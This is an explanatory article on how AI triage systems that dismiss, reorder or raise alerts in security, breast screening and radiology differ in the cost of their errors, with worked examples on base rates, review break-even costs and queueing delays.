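# AI systems that dismiss alerts and AI systems that raise them: why their errors differ and how to measure them

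## What it means for an AI system to dismiss an alert

Organisations use software to watch for rare events such as network break-ins, money laundering and tumours on scans. An alert is a signal that a case (a log event, a payment, a scan) may need attention, though people also use the word for a case that is waiting for someone to read it. Triage is deciding which cases get attention, and in what order. AI systems now do part of this work. Some add findings for people to check, while others dismiss cases, meaning they close them or filter them out so that no person examines them. The person who opens a needless alert finds the error, but nothing reveals a silent miss, in which an AI dismisses a real attack, crime or disease.

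Alerts can be dismissed without AI. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hillside about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2000), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, listed the crew's errors first among the causes. It said the captain failed to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the other two officers failed to cross-check him. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had contributed by deliberately inhibiting Guam's minimum safe altitude warning.

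That system tracks aircraft by radar and gives controllers a visible and audible alarm when one descends, or is about to descend, below a safe height, so they can warn the pilots. Controllers at Guam thought it produced too many nuisance alarms. From February 1995, new software blocked every alarm within 54 nautical miles of the radar, so the system worked only in a ring one mile wide at the edge of its range. With the original settings, the alarm would have gone off about 64 seconds before impact. According to the Board's findings, which appear in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), that was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to avoid the accident. It is less certain that the controller would have reacted, because he had stopped monitoring the flight and did not respond to a separate, silent warning on another of his displays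 in the last six seconds.

A general setting had turned off low-altitude alarms at Guam two and a half years before flight 801 crashed, so nobody there made a decision to ignore that particular flight. From then on, the screen showed no alarm whether or not an aircraft was too low. FAA evaluators noted the inhibition in 1995 for information only and did not ask for a correction, and their 1997 report did not mention it. When the FAA restored the system with adjusted settings 17 days after the crash, controllers began to get about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

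### Four things an AI can do with a case

An AI system that examines cases usually gives each one a score, which is higher when the case seems more likely to be real. The people who install the system decide separately what the score triggers.

An AI system can *raise* a case, which means it calls attention to the case and changes nothing else. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, flags chest X-rays that may show fluid or air around the lungs. According to the clearance summary on Innolitics's site, the software doesn't reorder the reading queue or remove anything from it. A specialist still reads the unflagged X-rays in the usual order.

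The AI can also *annotate* a case that a person will examine anyway, for instance with marks on an image or an estimate of risk. It can *reorder* the queue so that suspicious cases come up sooner and the rest later. Moving a case down without closing it is called deprioritising. Or the AI can *dismiss* the case. Vara, a Berlin company, announced in September 2026 that it had European certification for this in breast screening. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) explains that Vara's system may report some mammograms as normal with no radiologist looking at them.

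American device law makes similar distinctions. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was revising its rule for software that marks suspicious regions on medical images, a commenter asked whether the rule would also cover software that calculates a patient's risk of disease and software that suggests an order for the worklist. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2020) that both probably belonged under separate rules. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) contains the rule for worklist software. Software in this class notifies clinicians about urgent images but "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. Dismissal therefore falls outside the class. Even so, the FDA lists among the risks that a notification about one patient may delay the review of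 other patients' images, so a system that only raises cases still affects how clinicians divide their limited attention.

One model can fill any of the four roles. Suppose a model scores X-rays from 0 to 1. A hospital could page the radiologist on call whenever the score passes 0.9, print the score beside each image, sort the worklist by score, or issue a normal report for every X-ray under 0.05 and close the case. The model, its training data and its scores would be the same in every case. The hospital could also combine roles, paging the radiologist for high scores and dismissing cases with low ones. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the model's accuracy alone what its errors will do.

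Systems that give a verdict instead of a score work the same way. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studies large-language-model agents that investigate security alerts. The agents do first-line triage, closing each alert or passing it up for deeper analysis, and a closed alert may get no further review. A verdict of "harmless" dismisses an alert only because the organisation lets the verdict close it; the same verdict could instead go to a human analyst as a note.

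### Why organisations want dismissal

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, and in many queues it is tiny. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, has the best public numbers for computer security. It analyses 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing facility's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. The team had nine members. Even at 24,000 alerts a day, if all nine had worked every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 2,700 alerts to review, or one every eleven seconds of an eight-hour shift. Nobody can triage at that pace, and since 2020 a router has handled some of the alerts automatically, for example by blocking the internet addresses involved.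 These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, and they cover only network alerts, so the team's true load was higher.

Better detectors would help less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts as benign triggers, meaning the rule matched what it was meant to match, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is correct but useless to an organisation that keeps that version because an old system depends on it. At least another 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. AI agents are attractive largely because they can look up the local circumstances needed to clear a benign trigger.

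It may also explain an odd result from interviews. Kokulu and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues discuss, interviewed 18 people in security operations, who complained about the volume of alerts but were not worried about false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 20 more, and the common view was that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. On that view, the tools are working correctly but raise far too many alerts.

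The other motive is to reduce alert fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when people handle many alerts and almost none are real threats. People also seem to get worse at detecting threats when threats are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier work in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. It also cites a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues with simulated security alarms. One group trained on a set of alarms in which 52% were real threats, and the other on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, and the group used to rarer threats caught fewer of them and raised more false alarms. Even 12% is far higher than 0.01%, so the experiment indicates the direction of the effect in a working SOC but not its size.

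One response is to prevent the alert from being raised. An exclusion is a standing instruction that keeps a detection rule from alerting in a stated circumstance, and the blocked zone at Guam was effectively an exclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) explains why security teams write so many. The maintainer of a noisy rule can rarely remove the harmless program that sets it off. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work and is often impossible, lowering its severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting it gives up the protection. An exclusion takes only a line or two. One rule in the paper's collection alerts when somebody deletes important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer, such as those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender upgrades remove and re-create those tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded accounts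 that belong to machines rather than people, and those alerts stopped. Dhananjeyan and U consider each such decision reasonable on its own. But an excluded circumstance produces no alert, so it doesn't leave even a closed case to review later.

The case for letting an AI dismiss alerts is stronger when many of them would otherwise go uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports on a survey of 250 professionals by the security vendor Prophet Security. Respondents said their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, for lack of time or staff, and 60% said that such an alert had later turned into a serious incident. These figures rely on recall, and the vendor has an interest in them. Even so, they suggest that an AI that dismisses alerts should often be compared with a backlog of uninvestigated alerts rather than with a careful human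 reading of every one.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive and 100 are real, a base rate of 1%. An AI flags 500 cases for people to examine, and 80 are real. It dismisses the other 9,500, and 20 of those are real.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI flags the case | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| AI dismisses the case | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

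All the usual measures of such a system come from these four inner cells. They differ in which cells they divide by which.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | Share of real cases that the AI flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False-negative rate | Share of real cases that the AI dismisses | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real | 80 / 500 | 16% |
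| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the AI sorts correctly | (80 + 9,480) / 10,000 | 95.6% |
| False omission rate | Share of dismissed cases that are real | 20 / 9,500 | 0.21% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of dismissed cases that are not real | 9,480 / 9,500 | 99.79% |

The system appeals to buyers because it cuts the number of cases reviewers examine from 10,000 to 500 and raises the share that are real from one in a hundred to about one in six. But it also dismisses 20 real cases that no person will look at. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

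Accuracy is a poor measure of how well an AI system dismisses alerts. A system that dismissed all 10,000 cases would miss all 100 real ones, yet its accuracy would be 99%, higher than the 95.6% of the system in the table. The accuracy of dismissing everything is always one minus the base rate, so it rises as real cases become rarer. Negative predictive value has a milder form of the same weakness. It is 99% for a system that dismisses everything and 99.79% for the system in the table, although the first misses 100 real cases and the second misses 20.

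The base rate also changes the results when the AI stays the same. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were real and the AI still flagged 80% of the real cases and 4.2% of the others, it would flag about 432 cases, of which 8 would be real. Precision would fall from 16% to just under 2%. Only 2 of the roughly 9,570 dismissed cases would be real, so the false omission rate would fall to 0.02%, a tenth of what it was, even though the AI would still miss one in five real cases.

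A base rate depends on what counts as a real case. In the supercomputing centre's data, it is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Of the 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used to test their agents, 225 (18%) were attack-related, and nearly all of those came from an attacker probing for weaknesses. Precision measured on such a set will not hold in a queue where real cases are a thousand times rarer. One attack can also set off many alerts. An intrusion that Yang and colleagues reconstructed set off about 1,100, and a team could dismiss most of them and still catch the intruder. The worked example avoids this complication by treating every case as separate.

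The 20 cases were missed as much because of the AI's role as because of the model. Only dismissal makes the AI's error the final outcome for all 20. If the organisation had used the same scores only to raise cases, people would still have read all 10,000, and the 20 would have had about the same chance of being found as before the AI arrived. If it had used the scores to annotate cases, a reader would have opened each of the 20 with a low score beside it. If it had used them to reorder the queue, the 20 would have been somewhere behind the 500, and someone would have reached them if the queue ever emptied.

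An organisation that ran this system would know that the system had flagged 500 cases and dismissed 9,500. Its reviewers would find that about 80 of the flagged cases were real, but the organisation would not know that 20 of the dismissed cases were also real unless someone went back and checked them.

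## When a wrong dismissal costs more than a false alarm, and when it does not

The AI in the worked example raised 420 false alarms and made 20 wrong dismissals. A false alarm normally takes a reviewer a few minutes to close. A wrongly dismissed attack, crime or tumour goes on doing harm until it is found some other way.

Even a good reviewer can't catch the 20 wrong dismissals, because the reviewer never sees them. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where one test often decides who gets the next. If the first test misses the disease, the patient never gets the second, however sensitive it is. Wrong dismissals also produce no complaints, whereas reviewers who close 420 false alarms will complain, and someone may adjust the system. Most of the pressure on whoever sets the threshold is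 therefore to dismiss more.

### The same AI as a second detector and as a filter

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the real cases they read, and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the reviewer reads all 10,000 cases without the AI, they find 90 of the 100 real ones.

When the AI is added as a second detector, a case goes forward if either the AI or the reviewer flags it. The AI flags 80 real cases and the reviewer catches 90% of the other 20, so 98 go forward. If the AI is a filter instead, a case goes forward only if both flag it. Of the real cases, the reviewer sees only the 80 that the AI flagged, and catches 72. Statisticians call the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative". The table also assumes that the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the harmless cases they read.

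| Arrangement | Cases the reviewer reads | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms that go forward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer alone | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| AI as second detector | 10,000 | 98 | 2 | 894 |
| AI as filter | 500 | 72 | 28 | 21 |

Using the AI to raise alerts finds 8 more real cases than the reviewer alone, while using it to dismiss alerts finds 18 fewer but avoids 9,500 readings and 474 false alarms.

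A filter can't help a reviewer find more real cases if the reviewer reads the flagged ones only as well as before. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* about studies that simulate a filter on mammograms radiologists have already read. In such a simulation, the filter can't raise sensitivity or lower the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as before, but they might not, because real cases are much more common in the flagged pile and readers adjust to how common the disease is. Even so, a reviewer who caught every real case in the flagged pile would find only 80.

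### When the AI and the reviewer miss the same cases

The AI and the reviewer look at the same scan or log, so they will probably find some of the same cases hard. Suppose the ten real cases that the reviewer misses are all among the AI's 20. The filter then finds 80, because the reviewer catches every real case that the AI passes on, and the second detector finds 90, no better than the reviewer alone. If instead the reviewer's ten misses are all among the 80 that the AI flagged, the filter finds 70 and the second detector finds all 100. The filter's minimum of 70 is the sum of the two sensitivities minus one (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), a general limit that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* credits to Pepe. The two totals always add up to 170, so each additional miss that the AI and the reviewer share raises the filter's total by one and lowers the second detector's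 by one.

Most real pairs will fall between these extremes. In their review, Fanshawe and colleagues relate the combined sensitivity to the phi coefficient, which measures correlation between yes-or-no results. In the worked example, the filter finds 72 + 12 × phi real cases. With a phi of 0.4, the filter finds about 77 and the second detector about 93.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), by Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, mostly from the FDA, measured the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists' assessments in three sets of mammograms. It was 0.40, 0.45 and 0.67 among cancers, and between 0.07 and 0.29 among healthy cases. Some of these figures are rough, because two of the sets recorded only coarse ratings or a yes or no from the radiologist.

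An evaluation that assumes independence will therefore make a filter look worse than it is. In the set from Emory University, the radiologists flagged 76.3% of the cancerous images, and at one threshold the AI flagged 85%. If their verdicts were independent, the radiologists and an AI filter together would flag 65% (0.763 × 0.85). When Mastrianni and colleagues applied the AI's verdicts to the radiologists' actual readings, the pair flagged 69.7%. The low correlation among healthy cases also helps filters, because it means the AI often clears healthy women whom the radiologist would have recalled for more tests.

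Overlap also reduces the number of misses that a second look at the dismissed cases could catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among cases that the first called negative. With a phi of 0.4, the reviewer would catch about 13 of the AI's 20 misses, instead of the 18 expected if their errors were independent.

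### When reviewers cannot read everything

So far the reviewer has had time to read all 10,000 cases, but many organisations can read only a fraction of theirs. If the reviewers can read only 2,000 and pick them at random, they will open about 20 real cases and find 18. If the filter sends them 500 cases instead, 80 will be real and they will find 72. They will then have time to read 1,500 of the dismissed cases, and if they pick those at random, they will find about three more real ones.

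The best argument for letting an AI dismiss cases is that it can miss fewer real ones than the team was already missing. The team was dismissing 8,000 cases by never reaching them, and about 80 of those were real, while the AI wrongly dismisses only 20.

Reading alerts at random is an easy standard to beat, though, and most teams have some way of choosing what to read, such as the severity that the detector assigns. If a team's own method put 80 of the 100 real cases among the 2,000 alerts it read, the team would also find 72, and the filter would save it time without helping it find more. The team could also have the AI reorder the queue instead of dismissing anything.

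The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. Its analysts used to aim to add details such as severity to every entry, but NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The team completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to entries that meet set criteria and marked the others "Lowest Priority". Like an AI system that dismisses alerts, these published rules reduce the analysts' workload at the risk of wrongly setting something aside. NIST concedes that they may miss some high-impact flaws. It keeps every entry in the public list and lets anyone request an analysis by email, so an outsider who notices a mistake can get it corrected.

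### The break-even rule

Whether to dismiss a particular case depends on what a reading would achieve. A reading prevents a loss only if the case is real and the reviewer would catch it. The expected benefit is therefore the chance that the case is real, times the chance that the reviewer would catch it, times the loss from a miss. If that product is smaller than the cost of a review, dismissing the case is the better choice:

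**chance the case is real × chance a reviewer would catch it × loss from a miss < cost of review**

In the worked example, the average dismissed case has a 0.21% chance of being real. If each review costs $10 and the reviewer catches 90% of real cases, reviewing all 9,500 dismissed cases would cost $95,000 and find 18 real ones. Review therefore breaks even when a miss costs about $5,300. An organisation that dismisses these cases without review is acting as if a miss costs it less than that.

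Two corrections raise the break-even figure. If the reviewer would catch only 13 of the 20, because the AI and the reviewer find the same cases hard, break-even rises to about $7,300. The cost of a review should also include the further checks that the reviewer's own false alarms lead to. At the 5% rate assumed earlier, reading the dismissed pile would produce 474 false alarms. If each led to $100 of further checks and the reviewer still caught the original 18, break-even would be about $7,900.

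The average can also hide a group of cases that somebody should have read. For example, 15 of the 20 real cases might be among the 500 that scored just below the AI's threshold.

| Group of dismissed cases | Cases | Real | Cost to read all | Real cases found | Break-even loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 15 | $5,000 | 13.5 | about $370 |
| All the others | 9,000 | 5 | $90,000 | 4.5 | $20,000 |
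| Whole pile | 9,500 | 20 | $95,000 | 18 | about $5,300 |

If a miss costs $5,000, spending $5,000 to read the 500 riskiest cases would prevent $67,500 of losses, even though the average risk across the pile is too low to justify reading every case. An organisation can therefore judge its threshold better by the riskiest case it dismisses than by the average, because the threshold is in the right place only if even that case isn't worth reviewing. The loss from a miss also varies, so an alert with a tiny chance of being real may be worth reading if it concerns the server that holds everyone's passwords.

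In breast screening, the risk of missing a cancer can climb quickly as an AI filter dismisses more mammograms. Fan and colleagues reanalysed a simulation in which Yala and colleagues applied such a filter to 26,540 American mammograms, about 0.7% of which involved cancer. The published rates imply that, for every 10,000 screenings, dismissing the lowest-scoring tenth would miss about 0.35 cancers that radiologists had found. Raising the share dismissed from 40% to 50% would miss another 2.2, about six times as many for the same saving in work.

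Fan and colleagues weigh the cancers that a filter would lose against the false recalls it would prevent. They use an estimate by Abbey and colleagues that finding a cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. Dismissing half the mammograms would lose about 5.5 cancers per 10,000 screenings and prevent about 250 false recalls. At 162 to one, losing those cancers is as bad as about 900 false recalls, so the filter does more harm than good before counting the time it saves. When the filter dismissed only 19% of mammograms, the harm and benefit were nearly equal.

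Abbey and colleagues inferred the ratio of 162 from the balance that American radiologists strike between missed cancers and false recalls, assuming that experienced readers strike it correctly. They did not measure patients' preferences directly. For Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women, Fan and colleagues derived a ratio of 111. They applied it to a Norwegian simulation in which the AI dismissed 70% of screenings, and their measure of overall value fell by about 11%. That measure is zero for a programme that recalls nobody, so screening would lose about a tenth of its benefit. The calculation doesn't count the radiologists' time saved, and a country short of radiologists might accept that loss.

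### What false alarms cost

A false alarm wastes only a few minutes if a person checks it before anything happens. During the pandemic, Bank of America, which paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for California and other states, stopped properly investigating suspected fraud on these cards. It instead used a filter, a simple set of flags that automatically froze accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, fined the bank $100 million in July 2022. Its consent order (CFPB, 2022) dates the filter from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* says the filter harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders. They couldn't report problems online or at a branch, and people spent hours on hold every day for weeks.

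These customers knew at once that something was wrong, whereas a silent miss goes unnoticed, but few could reach a person able to fix it. The bank also used the filter to deny some cardholders' reports of errors on their accounts, so for those customers a false alarm about fraud also led the bank to wrongly dismiss their complaint.

*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in The Guardian in which Meta employees described a similar problem. They said that AI systems often remove posts they shouldn't, and that users find these errors harder to fix now that Meta has cut its human reviewers. Meta disputes that its moderation is broken. It says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

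Even when a specialist checks every alarm, the checking can do harm. Ho, Bissell and colleagues followed 903,495 American women for *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (2022). They estimated that 50% to 56% of women who had annual mammograms would have at least one false recall in ten years, depending on the type of imaging. Screening every two years lowered this to 36% to 38%. Most recalls lead only to more imaging, but Wang, Liu and colleagues report in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) that 7% to 12% of women screened annually for ten years have a biopsy that finds no cancer. They put the yearly cost of false-positive mammograms in the United States at $2.8 billion.

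A false alarm can also contribute to a later miss. In one American analysis that Wang and colleagues cite, 77% of women returned for screening after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to short-interval follow-up. In another study the drop was only about 3%, but the women who did not return had three times the odds of an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next is due. Women who skip screening may differ in other ways, so the false alarm may not explain all of that difference.

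Some correct alarms do harm too. Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have troubled the patient, who is then treated needlessly. Ryser and colleagues, whose work appears in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, estimated that 15% of the cancers found by screening women aged 50 to 74 every two years are overdiagnosed. About a third of those cancers would never have progressed, and the rest grew so slowly that the woman would have died of something else first. For ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, a Dutch model in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* gives an estimate of about 20%. An AI that dismissed one of these cases would spare the woman unnecessary treatment, but it would count as a miss under the usual measures. Nobody can yet tell reliably which cancers these are, so a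 programme can at most lower its estimate of the average harm from a miss.

False alarms also take time away from real cases. In the worked example, the second detector forwards 992 cases, of which 98 are real. If investigators can follow up only 500 and choose at random, they will reach about 49 of the real ones. The filter forwards only 93 cases, so they can follow up all of them and reach all 72 real ones. Adding a detector can therefore reduce the number of real cases resolved by a team that is already at its limit. Too many alarms may also lead people to turn them off, as the FAA did at Guam.

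### Where the asymmetry holds, weakens and reverses

A wrong dismissal does more harm than a false alarm when reviewers have time to review every case, would catch many of the real ones that the AI dismisses, and would have no later chance to find them. American breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, so no human would read a case that an AI dismissed. Many European programmes use two readers, so replacing one with an AI would still leave a human reader.

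A wrong dismissal does less harm relative to a false alarm when the real case has several chances to come to light. Customers usually complain when a thief empties their account, but money laundering may go unnoticed. One intruder can set off many alerts, and if the AI had an independent 20% chance of dismissing each one, it would dismiss three in a row less than 1% of the time. But an AI that misreads one alert will probably misread the next one like it, so three similar alerts may offer little more protection than one.

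Raising an alert is riskier than dismissing one when the AI's flag takes effect before anyone checks it, as with the frozen accounts, or when a correct finding would lead to harmful treatment. Dismissal is also safer when the alerts would otherwise sit in a pile that nobody reads, but that depends on staffing, which changes. In the worked example, reviewers find more real cases with the filter than by reading at random until they can read 8,000 of the 10,000 cases. Beyond that point they find fewer with the filter, so an organisation that adopted it during a staff shortage would have to reconsider it after hiring more reviewers.

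## Alerts moved down the queue instead of closed

Moving a case down the queue can delay the discovery of a real problem, though it seems safer than closing the case because somebody should still read it eventually. A reader can open only one case at a time, so each case that moves up makes others wait longer, including any real cases that the AI failed to flag. The added wait depends mostly on how busy the reader is and how many cases the AI flags.

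### How long each group waits

Queueing theory gives the average waits for a simple version of the problem, in which cases arrive at random times and one person reads them all. Flagged cases go ahead of unflagged ones, but the reader finishes the current case before opening a new flagged one. Within each group, the reader takes cases in order of arrival.

Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the waits in steps. A new flagged case waits for the current reading to end, which takes W₀ minutes on average, and then for the flagged cases already in line. If flagged cases take up a share ρ₁ of the reader's time and wait W₁ minutes on average, those in line need ρ₁W₁ minutes of reading, so W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁. An unflagged case waits for the current reading, for everything already in line, and for every flagged case that arrives in the meantime. Writing ρ for the total share of time that the reader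 is busy, the average waits are:

- **flagged cases:** W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)
- **unflagged cases:** W₀ / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]
- **all cases, if the reader takes them in arrival order:** W₀ / (1 − ρ)

Suppose a reading takes 10 minutes on average and the reader is busy 90% of the time. If reading times vary widely, following an exponential distribution, a new case that arrives during a reading finds 10 minutes left on average, because it is more likely to arrive during a long reading than a short one. The reader is busy 90% of the time, so W₀ is 0.9 × 10, or 9 minutes. If cases are read in arrival order, the average wait is W₀ divided by the fraction of time the reader is free, which is 9 / 0.1, or 90 minutes.

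Now suppose an AI flags 20% of cases, which take up 18% of the reader's time. Flagged cases wait 9 / 0.82, or about 11 minutes, and unflagged cases wait 9 / (0.82 × 0.1), or about 110 minutes. If every reading took exactly 10 minutes, all these waits would be half as long. The table shows how the waits change with the reader's workload and the share of cases flagged.

| Reader busy | Cases flagged | Wait in arrival order (min) | Flagged cases (min) | Unflagged cases (min) |
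|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 9 | 94 |
| 90% | 20% | 90 | 11 | 110 |
| 90% | 50% | 90 | 16 | 164 |
| 95% | 20% | 190 | 12 | 235 |

Reordering matters little when the reader is busy only half the time. When the reader is busier, an AI that flags few cases gets them read much sooner and delays each of the others only slightly, but if it flags half the cases, the rest wait over an hour longer.

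If the AI flags 80% of the real cases, the average wait for a real case falls from 90 minutes to about 31. The one in five it doesn't flag now waits 20 minutes longer than before, which can't be seen from the average alone. Still, that delay is a much smaller loss than a dismissal.

Reading flagged cases first makes the unflagged ones wait longer. In the example, 20 flagged cases each wait 79 minutes less and 80 unflagged cases each wait just under 20 minutes more, and both totals come to about 1,580 minutes. Under Kleinrock's conservation law, which is included in Virtamo's notes, one group can wait less only if another waits more, with each group weighted by the reading time it needs. If flagged cases take longer to read than the others, putting them first raises the average wait across all cases.

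Delaying some cases to read others sooner can still be worthwhile, because a minute's delay does more harm to some cases than to others. *Queueing Systems* (Odoni, 2006) gives the rule that minimises the total harm from waiting, which is to rank each group by the harm from a minute's delay divided by the average reading time. In the first worked example, 16% of flagged cases were real, compared with 0.21% of the rest. If delay harms only real cases, and harms them equally, a minute's delay does about 76 times as much harm on average to a flagged case. Flagged cases should then clearly go first, unless the unflagged ones include some other urgent problem.

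Everyone can wait less only if reading gets faster or more people do it. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) studied eight radiologists in Singapore who reported 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order. After a four-week break, the radiologists reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, using a tool that also drafted the reports. The median time to report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell for every class of X-ray, from 711 minutes to 42 for critical ones and from 826 to 88 for normal ones, which reordering alone could not have achieved. The size of the fall may partly reflect how the researchers arranged the sessions, and they warn against treating these times as patients' waits.

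### When nobody reaches the bottom of the queue

The formulas work only if readers can finish cases as fast as they arrive. Suppose 7.2 cases arrive every hour, day and night, and readers working in shifts can finish 6. The AI still flags 20%, or 1.44 an hour. That leaves time for 4.56 unflagged cases an hour, but 5.76 arrive, so the backlog grows by 1.2 an hour. After ten days the backlog is 288 cases, and a new unflagged case will wait about 63 hours.

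Flagged cases still wait about 13 minutes, hardly longer than before, so a manager who tracked only the urgent cases would not notice the shortage. If cases were handled in arrival order, waits would grow for all of them, and the clinicians expecting results would soon complain.

With more than two priority levels, the lowest may get no attention. Suppose the same organisation splits its unflagged cases into a middle group, with 65% of all arrivals, and a bottom group, with 15%. The flagged and middle groups together bring in 6.12 cases an hour, more than the readers can finish. As Odoni's lecture explains, the readers then spend all their time on those two groups and none on the third. The software may still list the bottom 15% as open, but while the shortage lasts, deprioritising those cases has the same effect as dismissing them.

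A queue may recover at night or at weekends, so a short overload need not leave low-ranked alerts permanently unread. A permanent overload will. The US vulnerability database's "Lowest Priority" entries are at risk of this because submissions have outpaced the team. Reading an alert late may also be of little use. An analyst who opens an alert three days after an intruder has copied the files has reviewed it, but too late to stop the theft.

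### Urgent conditions that no installed AI looks for

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA adapted queueing theory to model a radiology department with one AI that looks for one disease. They used the AI's accuracy and the disease's prevalence to calculate the share of scans the AI would flag, and found that such an AI saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments.

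*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predicted time savings with records from an American academic hospital. The hospital had installed an AI that moves chest scans up the queue when they may show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. During working hours, the average time to a first report on scans that did show a clot fell by 22 minutes, from 69 to 47, while the model had predicted a fall of 30. At night and on weekends and holidays, when scans arrived less often, the saving was about 3 minutes, too small to distinguish from chance. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

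The study did not measure how long other patients' scans waited, but the conservation law gives a rough estimate. Chest scans of this type made up about 3% of what these radiologists read, and the AI would have flagged roughly a fifth of them, or well under 1% of the queue. If each flagged scan was read 22 minutes sooner, every other scan waited about ten seconds longer on average. A single AI that looks for one uncommon disease can therefore help patients with that disease while barely delaying the others.

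But departments are now installing several triage devices, and the FDA has cleared more than 87 in about a decade. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the model to several AIs and diseases in a program called multi-QuCAD. It simulates patients and sends each one through two copies of the same department, one that reads scans in arrival order and one that uses the AIs. The difference between a patient's two waits is the time the AIs saved or added. The FDA has offered the program since May 2026 in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, for device developers and hospitals that want to estimate both savings and delays.

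The main scenarios concern brain scans. One radiologist reads them all, at 30 minutes each on average. Three conditions are urgent:

- a large vessel occlusion, which is a blocked artery that starves part of the brain of blood;
- a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain;
- a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding beneath the brain's tough outer covering.

For illustration, the researchers ranked the three conditions in that order of urgency. Scans taken with injected dye, which radiologists check for blocked arteries, make up 30% of the simulated queue. The rest are plain scans, which they check for both types of bleeding. Each AI has the average accuracy of a dozen FDA-cleared devices, so it catches 92% to 94% of cases of the condition it looks for and wrongly flags 7% to 9% of the other scans it checks.

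In the simplest scenario, the only AI looks for blocked arteries, and the other urgent patients have subdural bleeding. Mastrianni and colleagues kept the radiologist busy 80% of the time and varied how readily the AI flagged a scan. Patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the AI wrongly flagged about 20% of the dye scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with subdural bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the AI. When the AI flagged even more scans, that delay grew to about 50 minutes, and patients with blocked arteries saved less time because false alarms were now ahead of them too.

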